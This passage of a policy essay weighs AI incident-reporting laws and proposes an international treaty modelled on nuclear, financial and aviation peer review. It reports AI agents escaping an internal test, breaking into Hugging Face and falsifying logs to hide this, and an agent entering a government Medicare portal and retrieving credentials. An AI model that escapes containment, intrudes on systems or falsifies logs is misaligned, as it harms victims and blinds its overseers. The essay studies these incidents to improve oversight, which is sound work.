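Article 55 matters more for the incidents of 2026. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many different tasks and are powerful enough that a failure could cause large-scale damage. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

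"Without undue delay" is about as precise as the Convention's "timely". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This sequence is close to the preliminary, follow-up and main reports in the IAEA's guide, but adds deadlines.

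The five-day category is the most useful for learning because a breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the two best-documented incidents of 2026 both happened during a company's internal testing.

### California and New York

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of "frontier" models, the ones trained with the most computing power. They report to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Four kinds of "critical safety incident" count:

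- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly's committee analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

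Only the last category covers near misses, and its condition is hard to meet. If a model broke into a bank's systems but stole nothing, the incident would probably not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer.

Summaries of the law differ on who has to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) mentions only large frontier developers, while the committee analysis lists any frontier developer. The committee analysis fits the Act's wording better. The confusion may come from the penalty clause, which applies only to large developers.

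The report California requires can be very short. According to the codified text at Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include root causes, corrective actions or lessons, so California requires the equivalent of the IAEA's preliminary report but not of its main report.

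Few people will read the incident reports. The bill, as reproduced by the law firm Sidley, exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, reports that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the state may pass them to the federal government. The state has no duty to tell other countries about incidents, but they will be able to read annual anonymised summaries. The Office must start issuing these by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Because there are so few frontier developers, the summaries will have to be vague to hide which company each incident concerns.

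New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. The new office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the Act's definitions largely follow California's, it will mostly speed up reporting rather than widen the range of incidents reported.

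Only the federal government could join a treaty on behalf of the United States, and neither state law requires companies to report to it.

### Arrangements between states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 24 of this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports cover what the government has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies, so they resemble national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety rather than event reports. Article 25 also requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. No article expressly requires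 companies to report incidents to a regulator.

This treaty comes closer to peer review than any other existing arrangement. It lets the Conference decide what form the reports take and how to handle them, so the parties could set up something like Country Groups or simply file the reports. The treaty enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It was not in force at the end of 2025, and the Council's list of ratifications shows its current status.

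The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers a common form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. No company or government has to use the form, there is no deadline for reports, and states do not examine each other's use of it. Its main value is that it makes reports easier to compare, which the parties to the Convention still find difficult with their own reports. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the EU seeks alignment with the OECD framework. The OECD also defines an AI "hazard" as something that could plausibly lead to an incident, so governments that want reports on near misses already have a term for them.

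According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China first discussed an emergency channel in 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Officials revived the idea in May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic developed a model called Mythos whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

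At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

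Progress since then has been slow. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal.

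Even a working channel would mainly resemble the 1986 notification treaty, since its purpose is to warn the other side. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which is closer to the sharing of experience under Article 19, but neither government has announced any review of the other's rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would need domestic systems that require their big AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

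### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got out of a closed test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers store and share code and models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that there were nearly 700 agents and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

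| Date in 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| Later in July | OpenAI publicly admits its agents' part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

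The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Fortune's coverage that month. The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer worked out that its own agents were behind it.

It is uncertain whether any of the AI laws required a report. Nobody died, so in California only the category on deception could apply. The falsified logs support applying it, but it also requires that the agents deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. Californian reports are confidential, so outsiders have no simple way to find out whether OpenAI filed one. The EU code's five-day deadline may also have applied, depending on whether the models were already on the European market.

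A duty worded like Article 19 would have settled more of this. OpenAI, as the equivalent of the licence holder, would have had to report an incident "significant to safety" promptly once it knew on 20 July. It would be hard to argue that several hundred agents escaping a test did not meet that description. But the report would have gone to a national regulator with authority to license and oversee AI developers, which the United States did not have. California's emergency office can receive a report but cannot suspend a company's permission to run a model. Hugging Face would have had no duty under this wording, although it knew about the attack first.

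A nuclear plant's staff are usually the first to see that a pump has failed, but an AI developer may learn what its agents did only when an outsider complains. A reporting duty therefore achieves little unless the developer also has to monitor its agents. Article 19's opening words would help here, because a state could hardly claim to have taken "appropriate steps" if it never required developers to keep usable records of their agents' actions.

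OpenAI voluntarily carried out what would count as an extent-of-condition check under the IAEA's guide. It reviewed earlier training and testing for other organisations that its models had affected, and found several in Australia.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, also ran a website of Medicare statistics. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the non-public part of this site early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent used an experimental model meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of public products. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

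Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November allow a detailed chronology, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
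| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explains some delay but hardly four weeks, since a company can send a first warning before it finishes investigating. OpenAI also had a better opportunity to give notice than a public mailbox, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, as HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* reports. OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*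 (2026), and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

The email was also wrong or incomplete on one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), and a briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September repeated this. In its public statement ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Mistakes like this are normal in first reports, which is why the IAEA's guide recommends a second, fuller one.

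Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI took 29 days. But the New York law had not taken effect, the EU's rules largely exempt models still in testing, and California's reporting categories cover only incidents involving deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or deception of the developer. These rules probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident to anyone, and a report made under them would not have gone to Australia.

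Article 19's wording does better on the first point than on the second. The incident did little damage, but it was arguably significant to safety, because an agent with a harmless research task had entered a government computer without permission and its developer took almost eight weeks to notice. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it in a timely manner, again to a regulator in the United States. It would not have had to tell Services Australia, and doing so would not have met that duty. The American government and OpenAI would have had to share any lessons they judged "important" through existing mechanisms, but with no deadline, and there is no AI equivalent of the IRS.

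To warn Canberra promptly, a treaty would need provisions closer to those of the 1986 notification convention, but with a much lower threshold for notification. A round-the-clock contact point, like those under that convention, could have avoided the day and a half that the email sat unread, and perhaps shortened the eight days that followed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

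### The duty Australia is considering

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets neither a rule nor a starting date. It is weaker than the duty described in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". The government plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation in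 2027.

Companies that report in time can expect some protection from those penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The IAEA's guide includes no such protection for licence holders, but the case for leniency is stronger with AI, at least for now, because a regulator without inspectors inside the companies depends almost entirely on what they disclose.

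If the Australian law covers foreign developers, it will also differ from Article 19 because a company in California would report directly to the country where the incident had its effects. That country would hear sooner. But if many countries did the same, a single incident could trigger dozens of reports with different deadlines and definitions, and each regulator would have to enforce its rules against a company whose computers and records were mostly abroad.

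## Whether peer pressure could carry a treaty on AI incidents

A treaty could spare companies and regulators much of that duplication. Each developer would report an incident once, to one national regulator, which would warn the countries affected and pass on the lessons. Nuclear safety is an obvious place to look for a design. Many people have proposed nuclear institutions as models for AI, though most were not thinking of the Convention.

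### Which nuclear institution people mean

Two of the best-known suggestions for overseeing AI are modeled on nuclear agencies with different powers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the NRC. Of the two agencies, only the NRC can shut down a reactor, and only in the United States.

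Scholars mostly discuss the IAEA. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions, based on seven models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they often use the IAEA as a model, especially for setting standards and checking compliance. But "the IAEA" can refer to the agency's safeguards inspections, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, to its safety standards and voluntary review missions, or, loosely, to the Convention's peer review.

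*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls IAEA inspections the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. States accept the inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules on frontier AI and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His plan is close to the opposite of an incentive convention, since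 it would deny chips to countries that don't comply.

Other authors borrow from nuclear safety. Seokki Cha's 2024 article draws on the IAEA's safety regulations, though Hatz's summary of it stresses the obstacles: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and private companies dominate AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points to the IAEA's site visits, which assess safety culture, and reports that researchers have argued for similar audits of AI developers.

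The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) mentions the Convention only in a footnote. The main text credits the IAEA with "rigorous inspections" in nuclear safety and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the source. A reader could easily conclude that international inspectors enforce the safety of power plants.

The confusion matters because the usual criticisms do not apply equally to each model. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the nuclear parallel distorts the debate on regulation, and *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) urges policymakers to consider the model's limitations. The most common technical objection is that inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. A treaty modelled on the Convention would largely avoid this problem because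 it would not verify what states possess. It would still face the objections that AI develops quickly, that private companies lead it, and that governments disagree about the risks.

### The argument in four steps

The case for copying the Convention runs like this:

1. States will join a treaty without sanctions sooner than one with them.
2. A duty to run a national reporting system is worth having even if countries share little with each other.
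3. Competent peers can judge such a system.
4. Governments care about that judgement enough to act on it.

### Whether the states that matter would join

The Convention's history supports the claim about sanctions, since the mild treaty did attract the countries with the most worrying reactors.

For AI, however, far fewer countries matter. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the United States and China as the countries where developers build most of the leading models. The Convention's drafters could require that the first 22 members include 17 reactor states because no single country could then block the treaty. A similar clause in an AI treaty might give both the United States and China a veto. The paper also describes the view of Anton Leicht, a sceptic of regulation by other countries, that international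 instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control of its AI development as a strategic imperative. A treaty could therefore attract 90 members without including the countries where most of the leading models are built.

A duty to report incidents would require much less of states than most AI treaties would. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A reporting duty would not limit anyone's models, so it would not preserve anyone's lead. There is also some common ground, since people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build, as Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) recommend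 a broad framework treaty with specific duties on matters where states already agree. Incident reporting is a reasonable candidate for such a duty.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a small sign of Chinese interest. It calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, and its writing group comes largely from Chinese research institutions. It is not a statement of Chinese government policy, but its contributors are unlikely to think the idea politically unacceptable in China.

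If either country stayed out, the others could still require reports from companies that sell AI in their markets. That would be a poor substitute, because their regulators would have little access to the developers' computers and staff. So although states would probably join a treaty more readily if it had no sanctions, the number of members would be a weak measure of its value.

### What a national system is worth by itself

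AI development is concentrated in a few states, which makes it harder to get the right ones to join a treaty but makes each member's national reporting system more valuable. Good national systems in the United States and China would cover most frontier development even if the two governments never exchanged a report. If an American regulator learned how one company's agents had escaped a test, it could order the other American developers to check for the same weakness, as the NRC did with reactor lids after Davis-Besse.

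Most countries, however, have little incident reporting to build on. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some duty to report serious incidents, and recorded 78 instances where they confirmed that such a duty was missing. Eight jurisdictions had no such duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. In this sample, only EU law had a binding duty in force for companies that provide AI models. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

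One could reply that the treaty would exist to fill this gap. A country without a frontier developer could start with a reporting channel it already has and would not need a large new agency. Korea's financial supervisor asks financial companies to report AI incidents through its existing system. Guidelines from India's computer emergency team list AI-assisted attacks among the events that companies must report within six hours. These channels are cheap and familiar, and the officials who run them often already supervise the companies concerned.

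Borrowed reporting channels can also miss the most important incidents. Schwab and colleagues warn that a borrowed channel keeps its original reporting triggers. If an AI failure causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, companies may not have to report it, however serious it is. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by telling companies to report suspicions that arise through the use of generative AI. A treaty could require every party to adapt its triggers in the same way.

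A national system is worth having despite these gaps, but, as the Medicare break-in showed, it cannot replace a duty to warn affected countries.

### Whether outsiders could judge it

The Convention's reviewers include dozens of countries that run nuclear plants. In AI, the United States and China would have few real peers besides each other, and each would suspect the other's questions. There are also few agreed standards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) shows that even definitions of "AI incident" vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the World Internet Conference defines an incident by its harmful consequences.

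A country can judge a reporting system without hosting a frontier developer. Britain hosts none by Schwab and colleagues' definition, yet its AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Staff who can detect such behaviour can ask an American or Chinese regulator sensible questions about it. Reviewers with experience of aviation or finance could also tell whether a regulator investigates reports or just files them.

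Reviewers could begin without detailed standards. Schwab and colleagues check who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if the company does not send it. Only three of the 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence: two in EU law and a Brazilian rule for the courts. A Country Group could find gaps like these by reading the legislation. The IAEA's guide to learning from events would help with the later stages, since most of its advice on screening, root causes, trends and corrective action is not specific to reactors.

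Secrecy is the harder problem. An incident report can reveal a model's abilities, the weaknesses of its safeguards and the methods the model used to break into a system. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required much more trust because it risked exposing sensitive information. A company might also cite secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

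Reviewers can judge a reporting law without seeing the incidents, but a good law may hide poor compliance, which has long been a difficulty under the Convention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that this problem is especially serious in AI, because developers usually hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it.

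One advantage of AI over nuclear power here is that other governments may have their own evidence of an incident. They usually have none when a pump fails inside a plant, but when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the victim may have logs. The victim's government can then ask the developer's regulator when it heard about the incident and compare the answer with the logs. Reviewers would learn more about whether a reporting system works from a few such comparisons than from a long chapter in a national report. The comparisons would not help with incidents that stay inside a company, so for those reviewers would have to ask how the regulator looks for missing reports.

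### Whether three years is too slow

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 four years later, a gap only slightly longer than one review cycle of the Convention. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-2. A review of AI incidents on the Convention's timetable would often discuss models that companies had already replaced.

One argument for the longer cycle is that laws and regulators change more slowly than models. Reviewers in 2029 can usefully check whether a country has added a deadline that its peers found missing in 2026. Frequent reviews also take a lot of staff time, and many parties to the Convention struggle to take part even every three years. This is a good reason not to review every country each year, but a weak reason to wait three years between reviews of the two or three that matter most. The definitions of reportable incidents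 need to be reviewed even more often, since a list written for chatbots would be a poor guide to agents that act by themselves.

### Whether governments would care

The last step in the argument is the weakest, because no published case shows the Convention's review forcing an unwilling government to change its event reporting. A government that sees AI as a race might care even less about a mild written finding.

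*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification because of AI's potential strategic value. One of its cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, also relies on review conferences, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a party. This shows how little regular meetings can do about a state that has decided to deceive the others. The comparison with an AI incident treaty is somewhat unfair, because a government has much more reason to cheat on a weapons ban than on a duty to collect incident reports.

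Defenders of peer review can reply that it works best on governments that are neither eager nor hostile. A regulator that wants more staff can cite a foreign finding in its budget request, and a smaller country may want to look like a safe place for AI business. This is plausible for Canada or South Korea, but much less convincing for the United States or China in a dispute about one of their leading companies. A review probably needs consequences other than embarrassment to influence them.

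### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that the G7 created in 1989. It sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them through the FATF or its regional partners.

Officials from other countries read a country's laws, visit it, and grade both its rules and how well they work in practice. The FATF publishes the results. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and agree an action plan with deadlines. For countries on a separate blacklist, the FATF asks governments to order extra checks or countermeasures.

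The grey list imposes no formal penalty. Banks and investors apply the pressure by checking transactions more closely, charging more or leaving. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the list. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely than others to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standards. South Africa passed two amending laws in December 2022 to avoid being listed. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023, and removed it in October 2025 after it completed its action plan.

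This is much better evidence of changed conduct than anything in the Convention's record. But in 2022 the FATF found that although 76% of countries had adopted satisfactory rules, many still had serious trouble putting them into practice. An AI regime with a list like the FATF's might similarly lead many countries to pass reporting laws without producing many useful reports.

The system also has a fairness problem. All 15 jurisdictions on the FATF's first list, in 2000, were outside the organisation and had not helped to write the standards. Large economies face less pressure. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but its overall results kept it off the grey list. A similar list for AI might penalise Nigeria for lacking a reporting law but do little about a failure in California.

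### ICAO's safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, offers a closer parallel. Its auditors examine how governments oversee aviation rather than certifying individual airlines. They check a country's laws, inspectors, licensing and accident investigation, including whether it has a system for reporting incidents. An AI review would need to examine almost exactly the same things.

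ICAO began with voluntary, confidential assessments in the mid-1990s. Its members then agreed to regular, compulsory audits from 1999, and later to publishing the results. ICAO now publishes scores for different parts of a country's oversight. If auditors find an immediate risk to international flights and the government doesn't resolve it in time, ICAO tells the other members and publishes a "significant safety concern".

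The 1944 treaty behind ICAO obliges members to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and crew licences only if these meet the international minimum standards. If a country's oversight is poor, other members can therefore bar its airlines from their airports.

Thailand shows how quickly this can work. After an ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious weaknesses, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published a safety warning that June. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority in October and began to recertify its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning two years later. The American aviation regulator also downgraded Thailand in December 2015, so the pressure did not come from ICAO alone.

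The audits are fairer than the FATF's list in one respect, because ICAO applies the same programme to all its members, including the United States. They still favour rich countries, which can afford more inspectors. States also give up more control than under the Convention, because they must admit auditors and let other governments see the result.

| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | FATF | ICAO |
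|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Other parties | Officials from other countries, with FATF staff | ICAO auditors |
| Visit to the country | No | Yes | Usually |
| What the public sees | Summary of the meeting and most national reports | Full assessment and the lists | Scores and unresolved serious concerns |
| What may follow | More questions at the next meeting | Banks and investors pull back | Other countries restrict airlines |

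Similar consequences might be possible for AI. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body, modelled partly on ICAO and the FATF, should certify countries' oversight of AI, and that members should refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Belfield would restrict chips. Both measures are hardest to use against the United States, where they matter most. American companies design most of the leading chips. A country that blocks a leading American model may also hurt its own businesses more than the developer, whereas an airport that turns away one airline can usually find another.

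It would be more realistic to publish good reviews and let governments, insurers and large customers decide how to use them. A health ministry could then refuse to buy an AI system from a country whose regulator never checks incident reports. The consequences would be uneven, but states would not have to agree in advance to punish each other.

### An outline of a treaty

The following outline keeps the Convention's basic arrangement, in which each state runs its own reporting system and other states review it. It adds earlier warnings, clearer deadlines and much more publicity. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

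| Part | Proposed rule | Compared with the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Developers report to a national regulator within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and in full within 60 days | Copies the duty in Article 19; adds deadlines and covers internal testing |
| Threshold | An annex lists reportable incidents, and parties update it every year | Departs: the Convention leaves "significant" undefined |
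| Warning | The regulator warns affected countries within 24 hours of receiving a report | Departs: borrows from the 1986 notification treaty, with a lower threshold |
| Sharing lessons | Regulators submit the lessons of every full report to a restricted database | Copies the aim of Article 19; adds a named database and a minimum |
| Review | Every year for countries with frontier developers, every three years for others | Copies peer review; shortens the cycle where the risk is greatest |
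| Extraordinary meetings | Within 60 days of a major incident, at the request of an affected party and five others | Departs: the Convention needs a majority and allows six months |
| Publication | National reports, written questions and answers, and findings appear within 30 days | Departs: the Convention publishes much less |
| Sanctions | None | Copies the Convention |

For domestic reporting, an AI treaty would keep the opening words of Article 19, which require each party to take "appropriate steps", so a government would be responsible for its reporting system and not for every hidden incident. Each party would also need a regulator with legal powers and adequate staff, as under Articles 7 and 8. The main addition would be a requirement that developers keep records of what their AI agents do, including during internal tests.

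**Threshold.** Gomez and colleagues provide a useful basis. They tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response on ten cases, mostly real ones. Five cases called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. Following their approach, the annex would include:

- theft of a model's weights, loss of control by the developer, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm;
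- severe harm to people, property or essential services;
- groups of smaller incidents with the same cause;
- near misses that expose a weakness other systems may share.

The first category follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox triggers a notification. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU and Californian laws mostly require reports only after harm occurs, and a developer may be unable to see that harm. Developers could report minor near misses in monthly batches to avoid flooding regulators, since the British institute's test results suggest there could be many.

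Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would necessarily count as an incident. For such harms, developers would report statistics regularly, and a sudden rise would trigger an investigation.

Each party and each frontier developer would keep a contact point open at all hours. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement between AI companies and a national agency. The warning would give an affected country enough detail to protect itself. The entry in the shared database would come later and leave out anything that would help an attacker repeat the incident. Parties would use the database to look for the same failure in several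 companies' models. Schwab and colleagues found that no body in their sample has that job.

The annual report for review would be short and follow a common template. It would give the number of incidents companies reported, how late those reports were, and how many incidents the regulator discovered by other means. Affected countries would add their own dates. A country's total number of reports would not count against it.

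The parties to the Convention took 17 months to hold their extraordinary meeting on Fukushima. A sixty-day deadline for such meetings under an AI treaty would be too short for a full account of the causes, but long enough to find out who warned whom and whether other developers have checked their own systems. Requiring support from five parties besides the affected one would prevent one government from calling meetings just to embarrass a rival.

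**Publication.** The debates would stay closed so that officials could speak freely. A party could remove security details from a published document but would have to mark each removal. The country under review could attach a reply to a finding but could not block it. The OECD's working group on bribery already denies a veto to the country it is evaluating. Publication is the largest departure from the Convention and probably the one governments would resist most, but it would also give buyers, insurers and parliaments information to act on.

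The treaty would enter into force after 20 ratifications, whether or not the United States and China were among them. Until they joined, the parties would require any foreign developer selling in their markets to report incidents to one party of its choice, and the others would accept that report. This would give companies a practical reason to prefer the treaty to 20 separate sets of national rules, and perhaps to tell the US government so.

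Suppose a developer in a member country discovers on 1 March that an AI agent in an internal test has entered a foreign port's computer network. The agent damaged nothing, but it acted outside the developer's control, so the incident is reportable. The developer has until 4 March to tell its regulator, which must warn the port's government by 5 March. The full report is due by 30 April. At the next annual review, the port's government states that it received the warning on 2 April, four weeks late. The regulator must then explain in a published answer whether the developer reported late or the regulator's own staff delayed the warning. The treaty provides no penalty for refusing to answer, but every government and company deciding whether to buy AI from that country can see that the regulator refused.
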